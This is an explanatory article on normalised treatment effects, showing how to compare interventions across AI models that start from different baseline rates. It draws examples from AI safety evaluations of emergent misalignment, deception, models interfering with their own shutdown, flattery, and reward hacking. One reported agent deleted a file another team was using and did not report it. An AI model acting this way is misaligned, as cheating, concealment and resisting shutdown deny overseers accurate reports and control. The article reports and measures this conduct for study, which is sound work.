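# Normalised treatment effects: comparing interventions across AI models with different baselines

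## Treatment effects on scores that have a floor and a ceiling

A treatment effect is the difference between an outcome after a deliberate change and what that outcome would have been without the change. The term comes from medicine and statistics, where the change is typically a drug or a policy. In research on large language models, the change is to the model or its input, and the outcome is how often the model then shows some behaviour, such as giving harmful advice, flattering the user or falling for a trick question.

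A percentage score cannot go below 0% or above 100%, which limits how much an intervention can change it. If a model already flatters the user in 90% of its answers, an intervention can raise that rate by at most 10 percentage points, compared with 90 points for a model that starts at 10%. A common way to account for different starting points when comparing models is the normalised treatment effect, which divides each model's change by the largest change possible for that model.

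### The experiment and its measurements

In the basic experiment, a researcher runs a model on a set of prompts, then runs it on the same prompts with one thing changed. This change, called an intervention or treatment, might be a new system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), a round of fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) or a steering vector (a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activations while it writes). A judge, often another language model with a written rubric, marks whether each response shows the behaviour being studied.

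Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on emergent misalignment in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated prompts. The researchers gave the original and fine-tuned models the same prompts and sampled ten responses to each free-form prompt. Two judge models scored the responses for each behaviour from 0 (worst) to 100, and a score below 30 counted as misaligned.

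Although people worry about the rate of a behaviour itself, changes in that rate can give more direct evidence of its cause. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, gives an example. Suppose one model interferes with its own shutdown much less often than other models. It may have a weaker tendency to preserve itself, or it may just be less inclined to interfere with anything people have set up. The rate alone does not separate these explanations. Researchers can get more direct evidence about self-preservation by varying whether interference could change the outcome and measuring how the rate changes.

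The baseline rate, p0, is the share of cases that show the behaviour without the intervention. The treated rate, p1, is the share that show it with the intervention. The raw effect is p1 − p0, which statisticians call the average treatment effect. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested the model GLM-5.1 on 1,145 commonsense questions, each with a trap in it. The model avoided the trap 25.9% of the time at baseline and 57.4% of the time with a system prompt that primed it to think about physics, a raw effect of about 31.5 percentage points.

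A percentage-point change is easy to confuse with a percentage change. Eurostat's *Glossary:Percentage change* (2021) gives the standard formula for a percentage change: divide the later number by the earlier one, subtract 1 and multiply by 100. By that formula, GLM-5.1 improved by 122%. The two measures can differ greatly. Järviniemi and colleagues compare a rise from 1% to 5% with a rise from 50% to 54%. Both are rises of four percentage points, but the percentage changes are 400% and 8%.

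Percentage changes also depend on which outcome one counts. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), a base model misbehaved in 64.7% of cases, and one kind of fine-tuning lowered that rate by 16.3 percentage points. This is a 25% fall in misbehaviour, or a 46% rise in good behaviour on the same responses. The raw effect is 16.3 points for both outcomes, with opposite signs.

The floor and the ceiling are the lowest and highest values a score can take. They are 0 and 1 for a rate, and 0 and 10 for the scale on which *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* also rates how frustrated a reply sounds. Headroom is the distance from the baseline to the limit in the direction of the effect. For a rate with baseline p0, it is 1 − p0 for an increase and p0 for a decrease. The base model that misbehaved in 64.7% of cases therefore had 64.7 percentage points of room to improve and 35.3 to get worse.

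### What each case would have done

The raw effect is an average, so quite different combinations of effects on individual cases can produce the same value. Statisticians describe these individual effects with potential outcomes, an idea that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin later extended. Each case has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and the effect on that case is the difference between them.

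The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, illustrates this with twenty relatives of Zeus, some of whom receive a heart transplant. The example shows whether each relative would die with a transplant and without one, although in reality only one of these outcomes could be observed. Ten would die if all twenty had the transplant, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. But the transplant would change the outcome for twelve of them, killing six and saving six.

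Each case has two possible outcomes under each of two conditions, so there are four types of case. In the table, "yes" means that the behaviour occurs or, for Zeus's family, that the family member dies.

| Type of case | Without the intervention | With the intervention | Number in Zeus's family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | no | no | 4 |
| Always | yes | yes | 4 |
| Turned on | no | yes | 6 |
| Turned off | yes | no | 6 |

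The baseline rate is the share of "always" cases plus the share of "turned off" cases, and the treated rate is the share of "always" cases plus the share of "turned on" cases. The "always" cases cancel when the baseline rate is subtracted from the treated rate, so the raw effect is the share of cases turned on minus the share turned off.

In *A counterexample to the potential outcomes model for causal inference*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2021) uses the same four types to explain why a treatment has no fixed effect. A doctor planning a trial of a coronavirus treatment hoped to raise survival by 25 percentage points. Gelman replied that the effect depends on who is in the study. Adding patients who would survive or die regardless of treatment makes the average effect smaller. If only 2% of patients would die without the drug, it can save at most 2% of patients. Similarly, an intervention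 on a language model can only turn on a behaviour in cases that lacked it to begin with. Their share is 1 − p0, so the raw effect cannot be larger than that.

In a medical trial, each patient either gets the treatment or does not, so we observe only one of the two outcomes. Random assignment still lets us estimate the average effect, because the average of the individual effects equals the difference between the two group averages. It does not let us work out how many patients are of each type. GLM-5.1's two rates, 25.9% and 57.4%, are consistent with a system prompt that turned 31.5% of the questions from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. They are equally consistent with one that made the model fail every question it used to get right and turned 57.4% of all questions from wrong to right. The second explanation is far-fetched, but the averages alone do not rule it out.

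### What counts as a case when answers are random

A researcher can test the same language model under both conditions, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) lists this among the main advantages of simulated survey respondents, since the researcher can run the prompt with and without the economic news and subtract one result from the other. According to *Drawing Causal Inferences About Performance Effects in NLP* (Wankmüller, 2022), this comparison assumes that the effect does not depend on when it is measured and that the first run does not affect the second. Wankmüller thinks both assumptions can hold for language-processing systems, provided that no learned information passes between the two versions.

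Models usually sample their answers. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and a sampler draws one at random, so the same question may get different answers even without an intervention. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) treats the outcome as a random variable whose distribution depends on the model, the prompt and the decoding settings, such as the temperature, which controls how varied the draws are. The decoding settings need to be the same in both arms, or the experiment also measures their effect. Even then, a difference between a single pair of answers may be due entirely to random sampling.

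One way to handle this is to treat each prompt as a case whose outcome is a probability. *Causal Inference* gives the example of Zeus, who has a 90% chance of dying with a transplant and a 10% chance without it, so the transplant raises his risk by 80 percentage points. VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes*, call such outcomes stochastic counterfactuals. Zeus's probabilities are hypothetical, but a model's can be measured by repeating the prompt as many times as needed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that this is unusual, because people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts and doctors cannot undo a treatment to get a fresh sample.

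Alternatively, a case can be a prompt together with one particular set of random draws. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition. The model, the prompt and the sampler's random numbers together determine the output, and on a benchmark with fixed answers they also determine the score. The paper uses shared random numbers to compare different models, but the method works just as well for one model with and without an intervention. Each case then has a yes or no result under each condition, so the four types apply again.

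A coin game that the statistician Andrew Vickers put to Gelman shows fairly clearly why the choice matters. Everyone throws two coins, and anyone who throws a head dies. The treatment takes one coin away, which lowers the chance of death from 75% to 50%. Vickers argued that the population contains no hidden class of people who "respond" to losing a coin, and Gelman came to think that random outcomes are often the more natural model. The share of each type depends on how the remaining coin behaves. If it lands the same way in both conditions, the treatment saves 25% of people and kills nobody. If everyone throws afresh in each condition, 37.5% die only with two coins and 12.5% die only with one. The raw effect is 25 points in both versions, but the treatment changes the fate of twice as many people in the second.

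Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that this holds generally for benchmark scores. Sharing the random numbers changes how the outputs pair up but not the expected difference between the averages, so the raw effect doesn't depend on which definition one picks. But anyone who bases an argument on counts of turned cases has to state which pairing they assume.

### Several interventions or several models

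Comparing interventions on the same model does not require normalising, because they share a baseline. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* tested three system prompts on GLM-5.1, from a baseline of 25.9%. The score rose to 57.4% with the physics prompt, 47.8% with a warning about counterfactuals, and 43.8% with an instruction to check the premises step by step. Each prompt had 74.1 points of headroom, so dividing the raw effects by the headroom would not change their order or the ratios between them.

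To find out which of several models an intervention affects most, however, we need to normalise. The second model in that study, DS-V4-Pro, avoided the trap only 13.4% of the time before any intervention, which left it 86.6 points of headroom. If a prompt raised both models' scores by 30 points, it would not be obvious that it had helped both equally.

The same difficulty can arise within a single model when its behaviours start at different rates. Domingues and colleagues track eight behaviours, including deception, which already occurs at rates between 46% and 70% before fine-tuning. They consider the raw differences not directly comparable for this reason, so they divide each by its headroom. Järviniemi and colleagues test 23 models in 11 environments. When they pool the data, their statistical model gives each pairing of model and environment its own starting level.

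Testing an intervention on only one model avoids the problem but does not support general claims. Wankmüller argues that a method's effect on one system does not indicate its average effect across systems, since the size of the effect is unlikely to be the same for all of them. Estimating an intervention's general effect therefore requires several models, which will rarely share a baseline.

Comparisons across models also require the intervention to be the same in each model, and normalising does not ensure this. *Causal Inference* gives the example of Zeus, who would survive a transplant by one surgeon but die after a transplant by another, so "the effect of a transplant" on him has no single value. Researchers can give each model the same system prompt word for word, but it is less clear that fine-tuning is the same intervention in each, because the same data and settings may alter two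 differently built models to very different degrees.

### Three models with different baselines

Suppose a researcher adds the same sentence to the system prompts of three models and measures how often each one flatters the user. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Baseline rate | Treated rate | Raw effect (points) | Headroom (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 46% | 36 | 90 |
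| B | 50% | 70% | 20 | 50 |
| C | 90% | 94% | 4 | 10 |

Model A has the largest raw effect, nine times that of model C. Percentage changes give the same order, at 360% for A, 40% for B and about 4% for C. But C had only 10 points left to gain, so even a sentence that made it flatter the user in every response would have produced half of B's raw effect and less than a third of A's. C's 4-point change might mean that the sentence has little influence on C, or that C had little room to change. Neither measure therefore settles which model the sentence affects most.

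## Why raw effects depend on where a model starts

In the flattery example, the same sentence raised three models' rates by 36, 20 and 4 points. Part of that spread is simple arithmetic. The treated rate p1 is a share of cases, so it lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the baseline p0 from each part of 0 ≤ p1 ≤ 1 gives the limits on the raw effect:

−p0 ≤ p1 − p0 ≤ 1 − p0

Model A started at 10%, so its rate could change by anything from −10 to +90 points. Model B started at 50%, so its limits were −50 and +50, and model C started at 90%, so its limits were −90 and +10. The range is always 100 points wide, but the baseline determines how far the rate can fall or rise. An intervention that eliminated flattery would lower C's rate by 90 points but A's by only 10.

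### Two flip rates and the weight on each

The limits do not explain why a model ends up at a particular point between them. For that, it helps to split the cases by what happened at baseline. A share p0 of cases showed the behaviour without the intervention. The intervention turns it off in a fraction d of these, the downward flip rate, which leaves p0(1 − d). The other 1 − p0 of cases did not show the behaviour, and the intervention turns it on in a fraction u of them, the upward flip rate. Adding the two groups gives the treated rate:

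p1 = p0(1 − d) + (1 − p0)u

Subtracting p0 from both sides gives the raw effect:

p1 − p0 = (1 − p0)u − p0·d

The two terms on the right are the shares of cases that the intervention turns on and off. In Zeus's family, p0 is 0.5. The transplant changes the outcome for six of the ten relatives in each group, so u and d are both 0.6 and the raw effect is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.

The baseline therefore acts as a weight on the two flip rates. Upward flips can only happen in cases that lacked the behaviour, and downward flips only in cases that had it. If a behaviour is rare, u has nearly all the weight, and if it is common, d does. Two models with identical flip rates can therefore show quite different raw effects:

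| Baseline rate | Raw effect if u = 40% and d = 0 (points) | Raw effect if u = 40% and d = 20% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +36 | +34 |
| 50% | +20 | +10 |
| 90% | +4 | −14 |

The middle column exactly matches the results for models A, B and C. The sentence may have had the same influence on all three, making each model flatter the user in 40% of the cases where it otherwise would not have. The rates do not prove this, because other pairs of flip rates fit them too. For example, model B would also gain 20 points if u were 60% and d were 20%.

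In the last column, the same flip rates raise the behaviour in two models and lower it in the third. The formula can be rearranged to u − p0(u + d), so the raw effect falls linearly as the baseline p0 rises and reaches zero at p0 = u/(u + d), which is two thirds here. A researcher who tested only models above that baseline would conclude that the sentence reduces flattery.

Researchers can count some of these flips directly by running the same cases under both conditions. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) did this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, using GPT-4.1 as a judge, meaning a model that assesses other systems' output. The judge sorted 219 items from a message-screening system into three classes, once without an earlier verdict and once with a wrong label presented as the earlier verdict. Its accuracy fell from 76.26% to 68.49%, a drop of 7.76 points when calculated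 before rounding. Of the 167 items it first judged correctly, it switched 17 to the wrong label it had seen. Those 17 items are 10.18% of the correct judgments and 7.76% of all 219 items. Multiplying the first percentage by the baseline accuracy of 76.26% gives the second.

In a second run, flips in opposite directions cancelled out. When the researchers told the judge to disregard earlier verdicts, its accuracy was 74.43% with and without the wrong label, a raw effect of zero. Yet seven of its 163 correct judgments switched to that label. For accuracy to stay level, at least seven of the 56 incorrect judgments must have become correct, so at least 14 judgments changed.

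In a third run the researchers asked the judge to reason step by step. The wrong label then lowered accuracy by 5.48 points, less than the original 7.76, but it captured a larger share of the correct judgments, 20 of 149. The smaller loss is partly due to at least eight flips in the other direction. (The difference between the two losses is also well within the margin of error.)

### How far apart baselines are today

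Baseline rates differ enough between models to matter. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December to publish its own safety tests of leading models. One of the tests measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a weakness in how its work is scored instead of doing the task as intended. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

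OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% (confidence interval 1.2% to 7.8%), xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

An instruction that halves every model's cheating rate would lower it by 0.4 percentage points in GPT-6.2 Astra, from 0.8% to 0.4%, and by 31.4 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 62.8% to 31.4%. Even an instruction that stopped Astra from cheating altogether would have a raw effect of only 0.8 points, the same as a drop from 62.8% to 62.0% in Flash.

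The baseline also depends on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the benchmark, said that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. Such an instruction could lower Opus 5.5's rate by at most 11 points on CheatBench, and by at most about 4 points on Gray Swan's test.

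### Differences that vanish on another scale

Suppose an instruction lowers Astra's cheating rate from 0.8% to 0.2% and Flash's from 62.8% to 47.1%. The instruction works far better on Flash if we measure the drop in percentage points (15.7 versus 0.6), but better on Astra if we measure it as a share of each model's baseline (75% versus 25%).

In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. "This instruction works better on model A than on model B" is a claim about an interaction between instruction and model. Loftus (1978) showed in *On interpretation of interactions* that many such claims hold only on a particular measurement scale.

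Loftus gives the example of an imaginary memory experiment. People try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions, and the share of correct answers drops further in the second condition. The psychologist wants to know how fast the stored information loses quality, but the share of correct answers measures quality only indirectly, so the larger drop doesn't prove that people forget faster in the second condition. Loftus drew four possible curves relating the share of correct answers to quality, all of which rise with quality. With the same data, people forget faster in the second condition on two of the curves, equally fast on the third, and more slowly on the fourth.

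The same thing can happen with language models. Suppose each model has an underlying tendency to flatter, and the observed rate follows the S-shaped cumulative curve of a normal distribution. An intervention that raises this tendency by one standard deviation takes a model from 50% to 84%, a gain of 34 points. The same increase takes another model from 97.7% to 99.9%, a gain of about 2 points. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, describe the general problem that two additive effects can look like an interaction when the measure is nonlinear. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call such interactions removable and show how they can lead psychologists to wrong conclusions about forgetting and ageing.

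Some interactions, which Loftus calls crossover interactions, remain under every change of scale that keeps the rates in the same order. An intervention that raises a behaviour in one model and lowers it in another will do so on any such scale. The comparison also holds when the range of one model's change contains the other's. If A rises from 10% to 80% while B rises from 50% to 70%, A's effect is larger on any such scale because its range includes all of B's.

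The flattery example has no such overlap. Model A moves from 10% to 46%, B from 50% to 70% and C from 90% to 94%. Because these ranges are separate, a rescaling that stretches one range and compresses the other two could give any of the three models the largest effect. Choosing among those scales requires some theory of how the intervention works, or a practical reason to care about one of them.

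The choice of measure has changed how models rank in published results. In their main experiment, Kapetanovic and colleagues asked eight judge models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note giving a low score from an earlier attempt. The researchers drew that score at random, so it carried no information about the text. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's average score fell the most, by 0.706, compared with 0.254 for the small model Llama-3.2-3B. On Cohen's d, which divides the change by the spread of the scores, Llama ranks first at 0.71 and Claude fourth at 0.44. Claude is again more affected than Llama when the measure is the share of texts accepted (those scoring 4 or more), which fell by 22.3 percentage points for Claude and 3.1 for Llama.

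Reporting effects on more than one scale helps, because a comparison that holds on several scales is more robust than one that holds on a single scale. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained models to cheat on tasks where cheating does minor harm, then tested them on tasks where it does serious harm. Cheating spread further in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4.1-mini, in both absolute rates and relative increases. A third scale could still reverse that result if GPT-4.1 started with a higher rate of cheating than GPT-4.1-mini.

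### Testing whether a ceiling is to blame

Researchers need evidence before they attribute a result such as model C's small gain to a ceiling, because a ceiling is an easy explanation for any awkward pattern. The anchoring study shows one way to test whether a ceiling is responsible.

Most of the judges gave lower scores when they saw the earlier low score. However, many of the texts already scored close to 5, the top of the scale. Those scores had little room to rise, so any disturbance to the prompt might have lowered them. If this fully explained the drops, they should be concentrated among texts that started near 5.

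Kapetanovic and colleagues measured how far the average baseline score for each of the 160 combinations of judge and text lay below the ceiling of 5, and regressed the change in score on that distance. The change was about 0.2 points less negative for each additional point of distance (coefficient 0.211, 95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.408), as the sceptic would predict.

But judges and types of task differ in other ways too. A judge that gives high scores might also be easily swayed by earlier scores, for unrelated reasons. With adjustment for the judge and the type of task, the coefficient was 0.297, with an interval from −0.054 to 0.647. The estimate did not shrink, but it became too imprecise to rule out zero.

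Another version of the regression used the size of the change, ignoring its direction. If a ceiling effect were the explanation, changes would be smaller farther from the ceiling, and the coefficient would be negative. The coefficient was positive before adjustment (0.124) and close to zero after it (−0.016, interval −0.139 to 0.107).

In the simplest and most persuasive check, the researchers excluded every combination with a baseline of 4.5 or more and looked at the 60 that started between 3.0 and 4.5. Fifty of them still showed a drop, and the average change was −0.227 (interval −0.343 to −0.098). The researchers conclude that closeness to the ceiling is not enough to explain the drops. This seems right, although the wide interval on the adjusted regression means the ceiling may have contributed something.

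A similar check would work for model C. Its 90% rate is an average over many prompts, and C probably flatters the user only half the time on some of them. If the sentence raises the rate substantially on those prompts, the ceiling is a good explanation for C's small average gain. If the rate barely changes, the sentence probably has little influence on C.

### What raw effects are good for

The raw effect is still the right number for many purposes. Multiplying it by the number of runs gives the number of incidents an intervention adds or prevents. If each model performs 10,000 tasks a day under conditions like Gray Swan's, halving the cheating rate prevents 40 incidents a day with GPT-6.2 Astra and 3,140 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company needs those numbers to decide whether an extra safeguard is worth its cost. The safeguard has to run 250 times to prevent one incident with Astra, and about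 three times with Flash.

The number of incidents also affects users directly. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the target rate should be "very close to 0%" because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. In the example above, halving Astra's rate would still leave 40 incidents a day.

The raw effect in a whole population is also the average of the raw effects in its groups, weighted by group size, but those effects can differ when the groups have different baselines. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a treatment for high blood pressure. Over five years, it cuts the risk of stroke from 1.5% to 0.9% in patients at mild risk, and from 20% to 12% in patients at moderate risk. The risk ratio is 0.6 in both groups, and the odds ratios differ only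 slightly, at 0.60 and 0.55. The raw effect is 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second.

If 47% of the patients are at mild risk and 53% at moderate risk, the weighted average of the two raw effects is 4.5 points, which equals the effect in the whole population. (One formula in the paper swaps the two shares, but only this assignment gives the paper's result.) Statisticians call this property collapsibility, and the number of patients doctors must treat to prevent one stroke does not have it. That number is 167 at mild risk and 13 at moderate risk. Its weighted average is 85, but the correct figure for the whole population is 22.

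The same arithmetic applies to a company that sends 90% of its tasks to Astra and 10% to Flash. Halving both models' cheating rates lowers the company's overall rate by 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 31.4 = 3.5 percentage points, and about 3.1 of those points come from Flash.

Dividing by the room available discards this information, which matters most when a harmful behaviour is rare. Suppose a round of fine-tuning raises the share of conversations in which a model gives dangerous medical advice from 0.1% to 2.1%. That increase is 2% of the 99.9 points of room the model had. The same fine-tuning takes another model from 98% to 99%, which is half of the room it had left. As a share of the room available, the second effect is 25 times as large as the first. But over a million conversations, the fine-tuning adds 20,000 dangerous answers in the first model and 10,000 in the second. The first model is also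 the one that somebody might have deployed, and its users would now receive dangerous advice 21 times as often as before.

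## The effect as a share of the room a model has left

The normalised effect, N, is the share of its headroom that a model's rate covers when the intervention is in place. For an increase from p0 to p1, the formula is:

N = (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0)

In the flattery example, model A gained 36 of a possible 90 points, model B gained 20 of 50 and model C gained 4 of 10. All three fractions equal 0.40. On this scale the sentence affected the three models equally, although A's raw effect was nine times C's.

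Solving the formula for the treated rate gives p1 = p0 + N(1 − p0), which can be used to calculate the treated rate that would give the same normalised effect in a model with a different baseline. The physics prompt raised GLM-5.1's score on the trap questions from 25.9% to 57.4%, so N is 31.5/74.1, or about 0.43. To have the same normalised effect on DS-V4-Pro, which started at 13.4%, the prompt would have to raise that model's score to about 50%, a gain of 37 points.

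*Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods* (Hake, 1998) used the same ratio to compare physics courses and drew it as a slope. The graph plots each course's gain against the class's average score before the course. A straight line runs from each point to the 100% mark on the horizontal axis, and its steepness is the normalised gain. Courses that gained the same share of their room therefore lie on the same line. Models A, B and C would also lie on one line, which falls from a gain of 40 points at a baseline of zero to no gain at a baseline of 100%.

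An N of 1 means every case shows the behaviour with the intervention. An N of 0 means the overall rate did not change, but flips in opposite directions may have cancelled out, as they did when Kapetanovic and colleagues told their judge model to disregard earlier verdicts. Dellwo (2010) avoids this problem in classroom tests by separating the chance that teaching corrects a student's wrong answer from the chance that a right answer becomes wrong. These are the flip rates u and d. Calculating them requires the answers to the same questions under both conditions, while N requires only the two overall rates.

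If the baseline is already 100% and stays there, the formula divides zero by zero. Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, describes a food allergy test in which a doctor made a grid of scratches on her back and put a different food on each one. Hives appeared at every spot, but Cheng was also allergic to scratches, so the doctor could not tell whether any of the foods caused hives. Preventive treatments have the opposite problem, since a trial of a headache drug is equally useless if nobody in either group has a headache.

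Researchers handle such cases differently. Cheng leaves the value undefined. According to PhysPort's *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics teachers, one version of the measure drops students who score 0% on both tests or 100% on both. Baker and Jackson (2018), in *A new measure of treatment effect for random-effects meta-analysis*, set the effect to zero whenever the two rates are equal. Leaving the value undefined seems better for comparing models, because readers could take a zero to mean that a sentence has no influence on a model that already flatters the user every time, even though the experiment could not have detected any influence.

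### When the rate falls

Applied to a decrease, the formula above divides the fall by the room above the baseline, which has little to do with how far the rate could fall. This is the one-sided form. The two-sided form keeps the same formula for increases but divides a decrease by the baseline:

N = (p1 − p0)/p0 for a decrease

The two forms can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose an instruction not to flatter the user has these (invented) effects on two more models:

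| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate | 90% | 20% |
| Treated rate | 45% | 2% |
| Raw effect (points) | −45 | −18 |
| One-sided N | −45/10 = −4.50 | −18/80 = −0.225 |
| Two-sided N | −45/90 = −0.50 | −18/20 = −0.90 |

The instruction affected D 20 times as much as E on the one-sided form, but it affected E more on the two-sided form, because it removed nine tenths of E's flattery and only half of D's.

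The lower limit of the one-sided form depends on the baseline. If the intervention eliminates the behaviour, N is −p0/(1 − p0), which is −0.25 at a baseline of 20%, −1 at 50%, −9 at 90% and −99 at 99%. Model E could not have scored below −0.25 even if it had stopped flattering the user. For decreases, then, the one-sided form still depends on the baseline, which normalising was supposed to prevent. The two-sided form, which Marx and Cummings proposed for physics tests in 2007 under the name "normalised change", stays between −1 and 1.

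For the judge whose accuracy fell from 76.26% to 68.49% in the anchoring study, the two-sided N is −0.10, which is the share of its correct judgments that switched to the wrong label. The one-sided N is −0.33, because it divides the same loss by the 23.74% of items the judge had already got wrong.

The two-sided form also gives an effect of the same size whether one counts bad behaviour or good. The fine-tuning in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* lowered misbehaviour from 64.7% to 48.4%, so the two-sided N is −16.3/64.7 = −0.25 for misbehaviour and 16.3/64.7 = +0.25 for good behaviour. The one-sided N is −0.46 for misbehaviour and +0.25 for good behaviour, so the fine-tuning looks almost twice as strong when one counts bad behaviour.

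This holds in general. Recoding replaces p0 with 1 − p0 and p1 with 1 − p1, which turns a decrease into an increase. The formula for an increase then gives

((1 − p1) − (1 − p0))/(1 − (1 − p0)) = (p0 − p1)/p0

which is the two-sided value for the original decrease with its sign reversed.

Swapping the two conditions changes the size of N as well as its sign. Model A's rise from 10% to 46% has an N of 0.40, but a fall from 46% to 10% has an N of −0.78. This isn't a problem if one condition is clearly the baseline, such as a model without the added sentence. If a researcher is comparing two system prompts and neither is a natural baseline, they should follow Baker and Jackson's advice for comparing two medical treatments and report the effect in both directions.

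The two-sided form also changes slope at zero. At a baseline of 10%, a one-point increase adds 0.011 to N, while a one-point decrease subtracts 0.10, nine times as much. Baker and Jackson illustrate their measure with a bottle whose lower half is buried in the ground. The lower half has a cross-section of p0 and the upper half has a cross-section of 1 − p0. The volume of water is the treated rate, and the height of the water above or below ground is N. If the baseline is 10%, the lower half is narrow, so removing a little water lowers the level a long way. An N of −0.5 and an N of +0.5 may therefore correspond to very different numbers of responses.

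### A ratio of survival probabilities

The formula for an increase has another form, which explains several of these properties. The share of cases without the behaviour is 1 − p0 at baseline and 1 − p1 with the intervention. In medicine, where the outcome is often death, these are the probabilities of survival. Since p1 − p0 equals (1 − p0) − (1 − p1), dividing by 1 − p0 gives

N = 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0)

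The fraction on the right is the survival ratio. It is 54/90 for model A, 30/50 for B and 6/10 for C, all equal to 0.6. The sentence therefore reduced the share of responses without flattery by 40% in all three models.

For a decrease, the two-sided N is p1/p0 − 1, the percentage change in the behaviour. The two-sided form therefore always measures the percentage change in whichever outcome becomes rarer, with a sign showing whether the behaviour rose or fell. A share can shrink by at most 100%, so N stays between −1 and 1. Recoding the behaviour swaps the names of the two outcomes but does not affect which one becomes rarer, so only the sign of N changes.

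The survival ratios of successive increases multiply. Suppose a second sentence raises model A's rate from 46% to 73%. Measured from 46%, its normalised effect is 27/54 = 0.50, so its survival ratio is 0.5. The first sentence's survival ratio is 0.6, so the ratio for both together is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and their combined normalised effect is 1 − 0.3 = 0.70. This equals the effect calculated directly, 63/90, and is less than the sum of the separate effects, 0.40 and 0.50.

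### Other scales and chance scores

The two-sided form extends to any score with a floor L and a ceiling U. If an intervention changes the average score from m0 to m1, the formulas are

N = (m1 − m0)/(U − m0) for an increase

N = (m1 − m0)/(m0 − L) for a decrease

For instance, if the average frustration in a model's replies rises from 4 to 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, N is 3/6 = 0.5. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not change N. But N is no longer necessarily a share of cases, because half of the replies could have jumped to the maximum, or every reply could have moved halfway towards it.

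The floor affects N only for decreases. It is easy to get wrong because many rating scales start at 1, not 0. A fall from 3 to 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 covers half of the available room, so N is −0.5. Assuming a floor of 0 would give −0.33.

On a multiple-choice test, the floor could be zero or the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% when each question has four options. If c is this chance score, the usual correction converts a score p to (p − c)/(1 − c), which turns the chance score into 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1.

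The correction does not change N for an increase, because it divides both the gain and the headroom by 1 − c. On a four-option test, a rise from 40% to 70% covers 30 of the 60 points available. After the correction, it becomes a rise from 20% to 60%, which covers 40 of 80, so N is 0.5 in both cases.

Stewart and Stewart (2010) checked this with real students in *Correcting the Normalized Gain for Guessing*. At the University of Arkansas, 205 students took a five-option test on electricity and magnetism before and after a course, and marked each answer as "I'm sure" or "I'm guessing". Counting the guesses as wrong lowered the average score from 29.7% to 9.0% before the course and from 65.9% to 56.7% after it, but the normalised gain was 0.52 either way.

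For a mechanics test with 316 students, Stewart and Stewart report gains of 0.57 without the correction for guessing and 0.58 with it. These are presumably averages of individual students' gains. Gains calculated from the class averages differ more, at 0.52 and 0.56. Some difference is expected because real guessing doesn't follow the simple formula exactly.

The choice of floor matters for a decrease. A fall from 70% to 40% on a four-option test gives an N of −30/70 = −0.43 with a floor of zero and −30/45 = −0.67 with a floor of 25%. Scores can also fall below chance. Hake notes that students with firm misconceptions about physics may score below the guessing level, because the wrong options on such tests are written to attract them. A language model can also score below chance if it picks tempting wrong answers or gives wrong answers on purpose. If its accuracy fell from 70% to 10%, N would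 be −1.33 with the chance floor. Zero is the safer floor for any intervention that might push a model below chance.

### A formula with many discoverers

Entomologists were using this formula about a century ago. Some insects in any experiment die without being sprayed, so the death rate among sprayed insects overstates the spray's effect. In *A method of computing the effectiveness of an insecticide*, Abbott (1925) proposed a correction that uses the death rate of unsprayed insects as p0 and that of sprayed insects as p1.

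The World Health Organization still prescribes this correction in its *Standard operating procedure for testing insecticide susceptibility of adult mosquitoes* (2022). Laboratory staff expose mosquitoes to an insecticide for an hour and usually count the dead a day later. For most insecticides, a death rate of 98% or more means that the population is susceptible, and a rate from 90% to just under 98% means that it may be resistant. Suppose 98% of the exposed mosquitoes die, but so do 12% of those in bottles without insecticide. The corrected rate is (98 − 12)/(100 − 12), or 97.7%, which changes the verdict from susceptible to possibly resistant.

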